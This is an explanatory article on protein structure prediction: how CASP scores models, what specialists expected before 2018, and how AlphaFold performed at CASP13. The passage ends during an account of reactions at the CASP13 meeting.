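# What experts expected of protein structure prediction, and what AlphaFold did at CASP13 and CASP14

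## How protein structure prediction works and how CASP scores it

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, the order of the amino acids in its chain. Biologists have worked on the problem for half a century. Since 1994 they have tracked their progress with CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test held every two years. DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, first took part in the thirteenth round, CASP13, in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, came first in the hardest category by an unusually large margin. At CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind entered a new design, AlphaFold2. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, CASP's organizers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), judged AlphaFold2's models competitive with experiment for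 at least two thirds of the targets. Most specialists had thought that was still years away. How surprising the result was depends partly on what CASP's scores measure.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. Most chains fold into a compact shape in which some stretches coil into helices and others lie side by side as flat strands. The overall arrangement of these helices and strands is the protein's fold, or topology. A model can have the right fold and still misplace many atoms by several ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom).

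What a protein does in the cell depends heavily on its shape, and until recently biologists could only learn that shape by experiment. An experimental structure is a list of atomic positions inferred from data. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and infer the positions from the way it scatters X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they combine many images of frozen molecules. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on proteins in solution and usually yields about twenty slightly different structures instead of one. Of the 52 experimental structures used in CASP14, 42 came from crystallography, seven from cryo-electron microscopy and three from NMR.

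Determining a single protein structure can take years of trial and error on equipment that costs millions of dollars. Sequences are much easier to obtain, because researchers can translate them from a genome. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its CASP14 result, put the number of known sequences at 180 million and known structures at about 170,000, or roughly a thousand sequences for each structure.

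Computation can close that gap only if a protein's sequence determines its shape. Christian Anfinsen argued that it should in his speech accepting the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the field has worked on that premise since. Prediction is difficult because a protein has so many possible shapes. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated 10^300 for a typical protein, far too many for any computer to try in turn, although some proteins fold within milliseconds.

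Predictors therefore use evidence from evolution. Related proteins keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged almost beyond recognition (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). If someone has already solved the structure of a relative, a predictor can use it as a template and adjust it, which is called template-based modelling. Free modelling is the harder case, in which a sequence search finds no usable template. A multiple sequence alignment lines up the sequences of related proteins position by position, so that each column shows the residues that occur at one place in the chain. When two columns change together, biologists call this coevolution and take it as a hint that the two residues touch in the folded protein.

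### One round of CASP

CASP exists because claims of success had become hard to trust. Around 1990 several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly in real use. Lupas and colleagues write that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the answer. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP so that predictors could not know the answers in advance.

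CASP begins each round by asking experimenters about structures that are not yet public. For CASP13, it asked crystallographers and other structural biologists for details of structures they expected to make public before mid-September 2018. CASP relies on their cooperation to keep the structures secret. Under the current rules in CASP's *Call for targets*, the Protein Data Bank (the public archive of structures) can hold back a deposited structure for about eight weeks. CASP also asks the provider to block access to any other structural information about the protein.

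The organizers then post the sequences, a few at a time. In 2018 they released the first targets on 1 May and set 16 July as the last date for new ones. Automatic servers had 72 hours to return a model. Other groups had three weeks, which left time for slower computations and human judgement, though the organizers noted that human input had become rare. The deadline has varied. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) and CASP's *Questions and Answers* for the 2026 round both give two weeks for most of these targets. Groups in this slower, "human" track can also look at the servers' models before they submit their own. AlphaFold2 competed in the human track, although its team ran the system almost entirely without intervention.

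Each group may submit up to five models per target and marks one as its first choice. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. They see group numbers instead of names (AlphaFold2 was group 427), and they may not compete in the category they judge. The results become public shortly before a conference in December, where selected groups explain their methods. The assessments appear afterwards in the journal *Proteins*. In CASP14, 97 research groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions.

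Many proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold more or less independently. A model may get each domain right but set them at the wrong angle to one another, so CASP splits some targets into evaluation units that are scored separately. At CASP14, the 52 structures gave 68 modelling targets and 96 evaluation units. In most published figures, "targets" refers to these evaluation units.

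CASP assigns each unit to one of four classes according to its similarity to known structures. "TBM-easy" units have a straightforward template, "TBM-hard" units have a more difficult one, "FM/TBM" units have only remote structural relatives, and "FM" (free modelling) units have no detectable relative of known structure. An FM target need not have a new fold. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) note in their overview of CASP13, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, that the archive may already contain a similar fold that cannot be detected from the target's sequence.

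### The score

CASP's main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score", which assessors have used since 1998. It looks at one atom per residue, the alpha carbon in the chain's backbone. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and counts the residues whose alpha carbons lie within 1 Å of their true positions. It repeats the count for limits of 2, 4 and 8 Å. With P1, P2, P4 and P8 as the four percentages,

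GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Finding the best way to lay one structure over the other is the laborious part. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The program superposes the two structures on a small set of residues, collects every residue that now falls within the limit, and superposes again on the larger set. It repeats these steps until the set stops changing. It does this from many starting points and keeps the largest set.

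If a model of a 100-residue protein has 40 residues within 1 Å, 60 within 2 Å, 80 within 4 Å and 95 within 8 Å, its GDT_TS is (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75. In this model, 95 percent of the residues are roughly in place, but only 40 percent are precisely in place. People often read GDT_TS as the percentage of the protein that the model gets right, which is serviceable shorthand but doesn't show this difference.

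GDT_HA, the "high accuracy" version, halves every limit, to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. CASP introduced it in its seventh round to detect small improvements in models that were already good. If 20 residues of the same model lie within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA is (20 + 40 + 60 + 80) / 4 = 50, nearly 19 points below its GDT_TS. Three of the four percentages occur in both formulas, so the gap between the scores is always (P8 − P0.5) / 4, which is at most 25 points. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016) found that the gap is generally 10 to 20 points in practice.

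GDT_TS and GDT_HA together give more information than either alone. If every residue in a model is 1.5 Å out of place, 0, 100, 100 and 100 percent of the residues fall within the 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å cutoffs, so its GDT_TS is 75. A model that is perfect over three quarters of the chain and more than 8 Å out of place over the rest also has a GDT_TS of 75. The first model has a GDT_HA of only 50, while the second still scores 75.

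Biologists outside CASP more often use RMSD, the root-mean-square deviation. It is the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms, and lower is better. Because the distances are squared, a few large errors can dominate the result. If 95 residues of a 100-residue model are off by 0.5 Å and a loose tail of five residues is off by 20 Å, the RMSD is about 4.5 Å, which looks mediocre, while the GDT_TS is 95. CASP preferred GDT_TS for that reason in the years when most models had large errors somewhere. By CASP14, nearly all the best models were close enough to the experimental structures for RMSD to be informative too, and the organizers used a large set of them to work out a rough conversion between the two measures.

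### What the levels mean

Several authors have attached meanings to GDT_TS values. They agree closely at the bottom of the scale and less well at the top.

| GDT_TS | Rough meaning | Typical RMSD |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | A random model | |
| 50 | The fold is usually correct | |
| 70–75 | Accurate topology, with many details right | |
| 80 | Details increasingly correct | about 2.5 Å |
| 90 | Informally, competitive with experiment | about 1.5 Å |
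| 95 | As accurate as an experimental model, on the stricter view of Lupas and colleagues | |

The threshold of 90 matters most for what follows. It is a convention, which Moult described to DeepMind as informal. The organizers justify it by arguing that experimental errors make a score of 100 very unlikely, and that even the easiest targets in earlier rounds had topped out at about 90. But the limit of earlier models need not match the level at which experimental structures agree with each other. Li and colleagues measured that agreement by comparing structures of the same protein from different crystal forms. The scores were all above 95, and mostly around 99. Their method favored high scores, since it used the sharpest structure available for each crystal form and left out segments that change shape drastically between crystals. Still, the results suggest that a model at 90 usually differs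 from a good crystal structure by more than a second good crystal structure would. A commentary from the International Union of Crystallography, *DeepMind and CASP14*, similarly took issue with a CASP press release that attributed the differences remaining above 90 to experimental error and natural flexibility. The commentator thought this needed checking case by case.

Uncertainty in the experimental structure has little effect on comparisons between models. Li and colleagues estimated that a protein's natural flexibility gives a GDT_TS value a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points when the reference is an X-ray structure and 1.23 points when it is an NMR structure. This variation is too small to explain a ten-point lead on one target.

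A predicted structure can score high and still contain a local error that matters. AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, gives the example of an enzyme's active site, where a biologist may care only about the exact placement of a few atoms. Those atoms hardly affect an average over the whole chain, and GDT_TS ignores the side chains, the parts of the residues that stick out from the backbone.

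### Comparing one round with another

Each round uses new proteins, which are harder in some years than in others. The mix of classes also changes. CASP13 had 31 free-modelling targets, while *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* reports 39 for the 2022 round, significantly more than in other recent rounds. The average score over all targets would be lower in a round with more of these targets, even if the methods had not changed. A protein's class can also change over time, since a protein with no known relative in 2010 may have several in 2020. The evaluation units depend partly on how well the predictors do. At CASP15 the assessors scored neighbouring domains as one unit where most groups had placed them correctly, and separately where most had failed.

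The organizers deal with this by plotting scores against a measure of difficulty instead of quoting one average. For CASP13 they also compared the difficulty of free-modelling targets across the last three rounds, and found only very small differences. Just after that round, AlQuraishi warned in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), that differences in difficulty might have affected his own chart of mean scores. In 2020 he again worried that the targets might have been easy, but *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) reported that the organizers had found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. Easier targets are therefore a poor explanation for the jump in scores at CASP14.

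Charts of CASP's history also differ in whose models they show. The organizers' trend lines use the best model that any group submitted for each target, so they always lie at or above the line for any single group. AlQuraishi plotted the mean score of the two top-ranked groups. DeepMind's chart shows the best team's median score on free-modelling targets only, counting the best of its five attempts at each target. The organizers' line for CASP13 in 2018 reflects the work of many laboratories, because AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Their line for CASP14 in 2020 mostly reflects AlphaFold2, because other groups beat it on only four targets.

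Means and medians can differ by several points for the same set of models. AlphaFold2's median at CASP14 was 92.4, the figure in most headlines. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean of 88.0 for AlphaFold2's first-choice models and 88.8 for the best of its five models for each target. The means are lower because a few poor results affect a mean much more than a median. Comparing the 92.4 with another group's mean from 2018 would overstate the gain by about four points.

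CASP's official rankings can't be used to compare accuracy between rounds. They add up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the average of the models for the same target, so the same set of models would earn a lower total in a year with stronger competitors. In CASP's *TS Analysis* for 2020, AlphaFold2 has a total of 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, has 90.8. This does not mean that AlphaFold2's models were 2.7 times as accurate.

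## What structural biologists expected before 2018

Before 2018, specialists wrote a great deal about how well their methods worked and what limited them, but much less about when they would solve the problem. A few made explicit forecasts, usually without a date. Most of the other statements expressed only general optimism or pessimism, and the mood changed several times.

### Early hopes and the first rounds of CASP

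Structural biologists had misjudged the problem long before CASP. In 1951 Linus Pauling and his colleagues worked out the shapes of the helix and the flat strand from the chemistry of the protein chain alone. According to Lupas and colleagues, this success led people to expect that geometry and model-building would explain whole proteins, as they did for DNA. In 1958 John Kendrew's team published the first structure of a globular protein, myoglobin, which had almost none of the regularity they had hoped for. Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, quote the team's remark that it was more complicated than any theory had predicted. They also recall an early hope that simple patterns in the sequence, such as the order of oily and water-loving residues, would be enough to predict a structure, but no such patterns turned up.

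By the early 1990s the outlook had improved again, partly because experiments had become faster. The National Academies Press chapter *Fold, Spindle, and Regulate* says researchers could now work out in a year a structure that might once have taken more than a decade, and that experiments with recombinant DNA were starting to yield some rules of folding. There were also new computational methods. Some groups simulated simplified versions of the chain, while others used threading, in which a program lays a new sequence along each known fold and scores how well it fits. In February 1993 Chan and Dill wrote in *The Protein Folding Problem* that prediction would need both a basic knowledge of molecular forces and sophisticated programs to search for the right configuration, but they gave no estimate of how long this would take.

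The optimists of those years mostly claimed that they could already predict structures, so they had little reason to forecast when anyone would. The essay *We can fold it for you wholesale* describes CASP as an attempt to curb half-baked claims as much as to spur progress, which fits the suspicion of "postdiction" mentioned earlier. Researchers who weren't making such claims may have been more pessimistic. David Baker told The Scientist, for its *Contributors* page, that when he arrived at the University of Washington in 1994, people considered it almost impossible to compute the structures of natural proteins or to design new ones. But he said this after his own group had made progress on both problems, which may have led him to remember them as harder than they seemed at the time.

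The organizers of the first round of CASP, in 1994, wrote that plenty had gone wrong with the predictions and that this was the main value of the exercise. Only the known structure of a related protein helped reliably. Even with such a template, Lupas and colleagues write, predictors struggled to produce a model closer to the target than the template itself, because they chose the wrong template or aligned the sequences incorrectly. Adjusting the model to lower its calculated energy seemed to make the errors worse. For targets without a detectable template, the predictions were essentially random.

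The second round, in 1996, went somewhat better, particularly on the harder targets. The *New York Times* reported on it on 25 March 1997 under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". One of the organizers told the paper that the signs of progress were encouraging but "still a very long way from anything that could be useful". An assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". The organizer's remark, which gave no number of years, is about as close as anyone came to a public forecast in the 1990s.

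### Gains until 2002, then a slow decade

Accuracy improved steadily up to the fifth round, CASP5, in 2002. Dill and MacCallum give three reasons. First, the Protein Data Bank grew from about 1,600 structures to 19,000. Second, better search programs found more distant relatives of a target and aligned their sequences more accurately. Third, researchers developed fragment assembly, a technique for targets with no usable template. A program cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces and searches the Protein Data Bank for structures with similar stretches of sequence. It then joins these fragments in many combinations and keeps the ones that score best on a formula meant to recognize protein-like shapes. This often worked for small proteins, but large ones remained out of reach because the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the chain.

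After 2002, progress slowed sharply. Lupas and colleagues see little overall movement in the organizers' trend lines until CASP12 in 2016. They write that the standstill led some in the field to wonder whether anyone would ever find a solution. That is the most pessimistic view on record for the period, but they reported it in 2021, without saying who held it or when. AlQuraishi describes a similar ten-year stagnation in free modelling but says it ended one round earlier, with CASP11 in 2014.

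Specialists writing during those years were less pessimistic. In 2012 Dill and MacCallum agreed that progress had slowed since CASP6, but described that progress as systematic and incremental. The best groups could now, on average, produce models closer to the target than the best template. Free modelling had improved substantially for proteins shorter than 100 residues, although no single group was consistently accurate even on these. Because such gains came on easier targets, they barely show on a chart of the whole field.

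*Progress and challenges in protein structure prediction* (Zhang, 2008) reviewed the 2006 round, CASP7, where the program of Yang Zhang, then at the University of Kansas, had come first among the automatic servers. Its total score works out to an average GDT_TS of about 61 over 124 targets, most of which had templates. On the 19 targets with no template or only a remote one, his group's method found the right overall shape seven times, for proteins of up to 155 residues. At CASP9, in 2010, the best predictions reached a GDT_TS of 85 for about a tenth of the targets. Dill and MacCallum took 85 as the level at which a biologist could use a model to interpret a protein's mechanism or begin a search for drugs. They wrote that predicting the other 90 percent of structures as accurately "remains a challenge".

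The mood at CASP is harder to establish. Crow reports in *Go with the fold*, a *Chemistry World* feature, that the community was on the brink of abandoning the competition until 2014, when Baker's group began to get its predictions almost right. The participation figures don't suggest a competition close to ending. In 2016, 96 research groups from 19 countries entered 188 methods, which the organizers described as keeping up the high level of recent rounds. The number of methods had fallen from 207 in 2014, mainly because of rule changes. People may well have talked of giving up anyway, since organizers can doubt what a competition is achieving even while it stays popular.

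### Claims that the problem was nearly solved

Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick made the boldest optimistic claim of the slow years in a 2005 paper, "The protein structure prediction problem could be solved using the current PDB library" (the PDB is the Protein Data Bank). They argued that the PDB already held a good enough template for essentially every single-domain protein. If so, nobody needed to predict the shape of such a protein without a template.

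Zhang set out the evidence in his 2008 review. He took 1,413 representative single-domain proteins of 80 to 200 residues and searched the archive for the structure most similar to each, leaving out any protein that shared more than 20 percent of the target's sequence. Every target had a match within 6 Å RMSD over at least 70 percent of its length, and the average match had an RMSD of 2.96 Å over 86 percent of the length. He and Skolnick had built complete models from the best templates, with an average RMSD of 2.25 Å. That is a GDT_TS a little above 80 by the rough conversion given earlier.

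But the search compared three-dimensional structures, so it required the target's structure in advance, while a real predictor has only the sequence. Zhang found that threading programs, using sequence alone, picked a template with the right topology for about two thirds of proteins, with some alignment errors and an average RMSD of about 4 Å. He wrote that progress in closing the gap between threading and structural search had been slow or incremental for years, and that the search for distant relatives might remain a main direction of the field. Proteins of more than 150 residues were still a challenge for free modelling, which he called the "Holy Grail" because success would eventually solve the whole structure prediction problem.

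The 2005 title was a claim about what the archive contained, and it left open when anyone would be able to use it. As a forecast, it was too optimistic in that having nearly all the folds on file did not lead to a solution in the following ten years, because the programs could not tell which fold to use.

*The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2007) gives no date in its abstract, but the tone there is confident. The abstract describes folding as "once regarded as a grand challenge" and structure prediction as "quite good".

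Dill's former postdoctoral researcher Scott Shell disagreed, at least about the first part. In an article from about the same time by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, he called folding "the most prominent grand challenge in theoretical biology right now". In August 2008 *Science* ran a news story on the subject, with comments from Dill and others. UCSF's notice *Predicting protein shape* gives the headline as "Problem Solved* (*sort of)".

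These statements conflict less than they seem to, because people meant different things by the protein folding problem. Dill and colleagues divided it into three parts: the physical code that links sequence to structure, the computation of a structure from a sequence, and Levinthal's question of how a chain finds its shape so fast. They thought the third now had an answer, which may explain much of their confidence. Zhang was writing only about the second. By 2012 Dill and MacCallum thought it was no longer useful to ask whether anyone had solved protein folding, because it had grown into a whole field of research. Their list of unsolved problems still included consistently predicting structures to high accuracy.

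In the same review, Dill and MacCallum named several recent methods that they thought promised better predictions, including programs that infer from sequences alone which residues touch. They did not say when the improvement would come or how large it would be, but those methods did produce the gains of the next two rounds of CASP.

### Hopes placed in simulation

Some researchers hoped to avoid templates by simulating the physics of folding. The simulation starts from an unfolded chain in water, calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats. Researchers call the formulas for these forces a force field. If the force field is accurate and the computer fast enough, the chain should fold by itself.

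In 1998, Yong Duan and Peter Kollman reported an early milestone, a one-microsecond simulation of a 36-residue protein that took two months on parallel supercomputers and came within 4.5 Å of the real structure. IBM's $100 million Blue Gene project then aimed to simulate a protein about eight times as long for a period a thousand times as long. A slide in the University of Alberta's *Grand Challenges* gives the aim as simulating the folding of a 300-residue protein in water, which takes about a millisecond, on a machine capable of a quadrillion operations a second.

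Others thought volunteers' home computers could predict how proteins fold. HPCwire (2000) reported in September that Scott Le Grand, a molecular biologist turned programmer, was about to release a folding screensaver called Folderol. He believed his team could succeed where others had stalled. A similar project at Stanford University, Folding@home, became much better known and had more than a million registered users by 2012.

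None of this had produced a general method of prediction by 2018. The clearest success came from D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory that built a special-purpose computer, Anton, for simulating biological molecules. In 2011 its researchers simulated 12 small proteins folding and unfolding more than 400 times, reaching structures within 4.5 Å of experiment. Dill and MacCallum thought this was reason for optimism about detailed simulation, but added that it worked only on a limited set of small, simple folds. In *Taming the complexity of protein folding*, Bowman, Voelz and Pande (2011) discussed both how proteins fold and what they fold into. They expected that a solution would ultimately take a combination of theory and experiment, but did not say when it would come.

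Blue Gene's goal was too optimistic as a forecast about folding, but the machines proved useful, and by 2012 scientists were also using them to study the brain, materials and the weather. But simulation did better than many had expected. Delarue and Koehl (2018), in *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, recall that the field had long thought simulation would work only for small peptides unless researchers added other information, and that a few projects had proved this wrong.

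### Hopes placed in more structures

Supporters of structural genomics, by contrast, wanted to determine the structures of enough carefully chosen proteins by experiment that almost every remaining protein would have a relative close enough to serve as a template. Laboratories would need to work much faster than before. In the early 1990s, seven researchers at Yale University spent more than two years on the structure of a single protein, GroEL (Science, 2008).

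The computer scientist Sorin Istrail argued for this approach in 2000. He said that the area was "in a big deadlock" and that the 6,000 or 7,000 structures then in the database were too few to work out the principles of folding. According to Mithral's *Can we simulate life's machinery?* (2000), he wanted 50,000, produced by an industrial effort. Few statements from the period include a number, and his was a requirement rather than a prediction. The archive held about 40,000 structures when Zhang wrote in 2008 and more than 80,000 by 2012, so it passed Istrail's figure in the middle of the slow decade. Many of the new entries resembled old ones, and Dill and MacCallum counted only about 1,200 distinct folds among the 80,000.

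In the United States, the National Institutes of Health funded the largest such programme, the Protein Structure Initiative, which aimed to build a full library of natural folds, partly to help prediction. Delarue and Koehl note that the agency ended it in 2015 because of the cost, long before it had reached its goal. The programme's centres had supplied most of CASP's targets in recent rounds. CASP's organizers wrote that the closure had threatened the 2016 round with a crisis, until individual research groups provided enough unpublished structures.

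### The last outlooks before CASP13

Optimism grew after the 2014 round, in which predictors used coevolution to build accurate models of two relatively large proteins that had no template. Two targets were limited evidence, but by 2016 most groups had adopted the new methods. Moult, Kryshtafovych and colleagues published the organizers' overview of the 2016 round, CASP12, in March 2018, nine months before the CASP13 results.

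They reported a dramatic improvement in free modelling. Predictors had almost never produced models with the right fold, which usually means a GDT_TS above about 50, for targets longer than 100 residues. In 2016 they exceeded that score for half of the 32 targets of that length, many by a wide margin. The organizers attributed the improvement mainly to better predictions of which residues touch. In one example, the alignment contained 5,095 sequences and the most confident predicted contacts were all correct. The best model for that target reached a GDT_TS of 80, while 20 models from automatic servers averaged 39.

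The count takes the best model that any group submitted for each target, so no group reached a GDT_TS of 50 on any long target in the other half. Success depended heavily on deep alignments, which many proteins lack. Template-based models also improved in 2016 and were still the most accurate, but the organizers wrote that computed models were "still seldom as accurate as X-ray experimental structures".

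The organizers expected contact-based methods to become more and more useful, because genome sequencing was making alignments deeper every year. They were more reserved about refinement, the final stage of improving a model that is already roughly right. Refinement methods had grown more powerful, but they sometimes moved a model further from the true structure, and the organizers could not yet recommend them for routine use. Many in the field had believed that refinement would have to return to physics for models to reach experimental accuracy. The overview contains no forecast of CASP13 scores or estimate of when models would match experiment.

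Baker sounded much more confident. "We've mostly solved the folding problem," he told The New York Times (2017) in an article of 26 December, a year before the CASP13 results. The article was about protein design, in which researchers choose a shape and look for a sequence that will fold into it. Baker's group had made thousands of new proteins, all with short chains, that folded into the planned shapes. His statement would have been plainly too optimistic as a claim about predicting natural proteins, given the CASP12 results, and he said in the same interview that natural proteins had subtleties "that we still don't understand".

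Crow's feature also reports that some researchers thought the prediction of folded structures "could be solved pretty soon". He wrote it some time after the 2014 round. If he wrote it after CASP13, the quote is much weaker evidence of what researchers expected before 2018.

Delarue and Koehl published their review on 24 July 2018, eight days after the last date for new CASP13 targets. They were impressed by contact prediction and advised readers to watch the coming results closely. But they thought that getting from a list of contacts to a full structure, the next step, was "by no means an easy problem", because the contacts were noisy and showed only whether two residues touched. They expected significant new methods to solve it, without saying when, and another challenge to follow. They saw a growing consensus that current refinement techniques had reached a plateau. Another group had asked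 whether the prediction of helices and strands, a much smaller problem, had entered its "final stretch", and Delarue and Koehl responded with caution.

### What can be concluded without numbers

In the statements quoted here, no one names a year in which computed structures would match experimental ones, gives a probability, or predicts a GDT_TS for a coming round. It is therefore impossible to say by how many years specialists were wrong, or whether the typical expert before CASP13 had 2025 or 2050 in mind. The organizers' overview of March 2018 is compatible both with expecting a solution in ten years and with expecting none in a lifetime.

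The people closest to the work probably did not think experimental accuracy was only one or two CASP rounds away. They described the remaining obstacles as serious, and they expected progress to come from deeper alignments, better use of contacts and gradual improvement in refinement. Even the optimists had more limited goals in mind, such as the completeness of the archive or the design of small proteins.

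Later recollections describe even lower expectations, but they deserve less weight because the writers already knew the outcome, and a dramatic result makes earlier expectations look lower. *AI revolutions in biology*, a commentary published after AlphaFold2, calls the solution something that "most of us did not expect to happen in our lifetimes". Many biologists may have felt this way, and the statement agrees with the doubts that Lupas and colleagues describe.

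Nobody is on record as having forecast the top score at CASP13, so AlQuraishi later constructed an estimate. He extended the average rate of improvement from CASP10 to CASP12 by one round, which gives the score the leading group would have reached if that pace had continued. This estimate is higher than a trend fitted to all the rounds since 2002 would give, because CASP10 to CASP12 came after most of the slow decade and included the gains from coevolution.

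## CASP13 in 2018: the first jump and the forecasts that followed

AlphaFold scored well above AlQuraishi's extrapolation of the recent trend. He estimated that its improvement over the best result of 2016 was about 1.8 times the average gain per round. Its lead over the other groups in 2018 is harder to judge, because many of them had also improved and the measures disagree.

### The scores

DeepMind had worked on AlphaFold for two years when it entered CASP13 as one of 98 groups. The system used no templates. It predicted distances between residues with a neural network and then looked for a shape that fitted them. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the team's own account, compares AlphaFold with the other entries on 43 targets: the 31 free-modelling targets and 12 more with only remote structural relatives.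 One measure was the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well a model's overall backbone matches the real one. The paper counts a model as highly accurate if it scored 0.7 or more.

| Measure | AlphaFold | Best other group |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate models, out of 43 targets | 24 | 14 |
| Total z-score, 31 free-modelling targets | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Total z-score, the same 43 targets | 68.3 | 48.2 |
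| Mean GDT_TS, hardest class | 58 | about 52 |
| Mean GDT_TS, 112 targets, including template-based ones | 70.5 | 71.7 |

AlphaFold was far ahead on a few targets. One was T0990, a 552-residue protein whose three domains all had new folds. In their slides for the CASP13 meeting, *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, Evans, Jumper and colleagues reported GDT_TS scores of 85, 46 and 49 for the three domains, with leads of 17, 16 and 30 points. But the scores of 46 and 49 were still just below 50, the level at which the fold is usually correct.

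The organizers' trend line rose most for the hardest targets, from roughly 40 GDT_TS in 2016 to above 60 in 2018. The line shows the best model from any group, and AlphaFold supplied only about a third of those models. When Kryshtafovych and colleagues instead averaged the six best groups on each target, they found a similar but less pronounced rise.

Progress in contact prediction was just as widespread. The best group's average precision on free-modelling targets, meaning the share of its most confident long-range contacts that were correct, rose from 47 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2018. Several groups did about equally well. According to *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*, the best group of 2016 would not have made the top third in 2018. For ten of the 31 free-modelling targets, the best set of top contacts contained no errors.

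When DeepMind converted AlphaFold's predicted distances into contacts, their precision on the free-modelling targets matched that of the best contact-prediction group. AlphaFold's lead in the finished models must therefore have come mostly from the extra information in the distances and from the way it built structures out of them.

### Where the figure of 1.8 comes from

The 1.8 is AlphaFold's gain divided by the average gain per round from CASP10 to CASP12. If S10, S12 and S13 are the top-ranked group's mean GDT_TS in those rounds, the calculation is

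(S13 − S12) / ((S12 − S10) / 2) ≈ 1.8

The second-best entry, an automatic server from Yang Zhang's group, improved on the 2016 result by almost exactly the average gain between CASP rounds. AlQuraishi described CASP13 as roughly "two CASPs in one" because the field as a whole had made one round's normal progress and AlphaFold had added nearly as much again.

How large AlphaFold's gain looks depends on the baseline. It was nearly twice the recent average, but AlQuraishi wrote in the same post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, that the advance from CASP11 to CASP12 had been about as large in absolute terms. Both statements can hold only if the top score had hardly moved from CASP10 to CASP11. If the average of those two gains is set to 1 and the later gain is 1.8, the earlier one is only 0.2. Measured against the flat decade before CASP11, AlphaFold's gain would look many times larger than normal.

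AlQuraishi asked readers to take his unit of "one CASP" with "a mountainful of salt", since it depended on just the past few rounds. Besides the differences in difficulty mentioned earlier, he pointed out that the assessors' top-ranked group is not always the group with the highest mean GDT_TS. The two differed at CASP10, which is one end of his baseline. He also drew a second chart using GDT_HA, the stricter score. The trend was still good, but the scores were much further from a solution.

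AlQuraishi thought the publicity had made the advance look more exceptional than it was. He argued that an academic group with the same improvement would not have made the same headlines, and that the comparable advance of 2016 had made few if any. But he still called AlphaFold "an anomalous leap". In the peer-reviewed version of May 2019, he rounded the figure up from 1.8 times the recent rate to roughly twice.

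### Doubts about the lead

One objection at the time was that the official ranking used z-scores, which favour methods that differ from the rest. Suppose a new method scores 60 on a target where the other groups average 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Its z-score is 2. If half the groups had used the same method and also scored 60, the average would be 50 and the standard deviation at least 10, so its z-score would be at most 1. The situation of groups that work from templates resembles this second case, because they often find the same templates and build similar models.

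The ranking formula also counts a below-average model as average, so a method loses nothing extra by failing badly. AlphaFold failed badly on some targets, including two template-based ones where the DeepMind slides show it 35 and 38 points behind. These two had little effect on its total z-score, but in a plain average over 112 targets, closing those gaps would have raised its score by about 0.65 points, more than half of its distance from first place.

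That plain average put Zhang's group first with 71.7, MULTICOM, from the University of Missouri, second with 71.0, and AlphaFold third with 70.5. AlphaFold was not designed to win this comparison, because over half of the targets had usable templates and it did not use them. On the template-based targets alone, it ranked fourth when groups were judged by their first-choice models and first when they were judged by the best of five. Zhang's group won that category in the official ranking. The MULTICOM team's paper, *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019), reported that MULTICOM came third both with templates and without.

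*Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, the assessors' report by Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019), found that a good template was still the best starting point when one existed. When only poorer templates were available, deep learning could do very well without explicitly using one. AlphaFold was therefore strongest where older methods had the least information to use, and a biologist whose protein had a close relative in the archive gained little from it.

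AlphaFold also led in free modelling on measures that don't depend on how the other groups did, so the z-score objection does not explain away its lead. Its mean GDT_TS was about six points higher, and it had 24 highly accurate models against 14. The gap in the number of accurate models is probably close to its largest at the threshold used, though. Senior and colleagues note that AlphaFold's advantage was particularly clear at TM-scores between 0.6 and 0.7, so a different threshold could have given a smaller gap.

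The 43 targets also include the 12 with remote relatives. AlphaFold was the best method available for the 31 strict free-modelling targets, but *CopulaNet*, a later paper on a competing method, reported highly accurate AlphaFold models for only 12 of them, with a mean TM-score of 0.58.

### Reactions at the meeting

Most of what is known about the mood in December 2018 comes from AlQuraishi. He had entered CASP13 with his own method, which did poorly, so he was not a neutral observer. He wrote that at least one researcher asked him "What just happened?" and that most of the academics he spoke to felt the same way.

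Some specialists had expected a different winner. A few weeks before the results came out, Jinbo Xu, whose group had helped introduce deep learning to contact prediction, posted a preprint on predicting distances. His method did well on some of the CASP13 targets, and AlQuraishi recalled a "buzz" that it would win. These specialists had apparently guessed that distance prediction would matter that year, but expected the wrong group to make the most of it.

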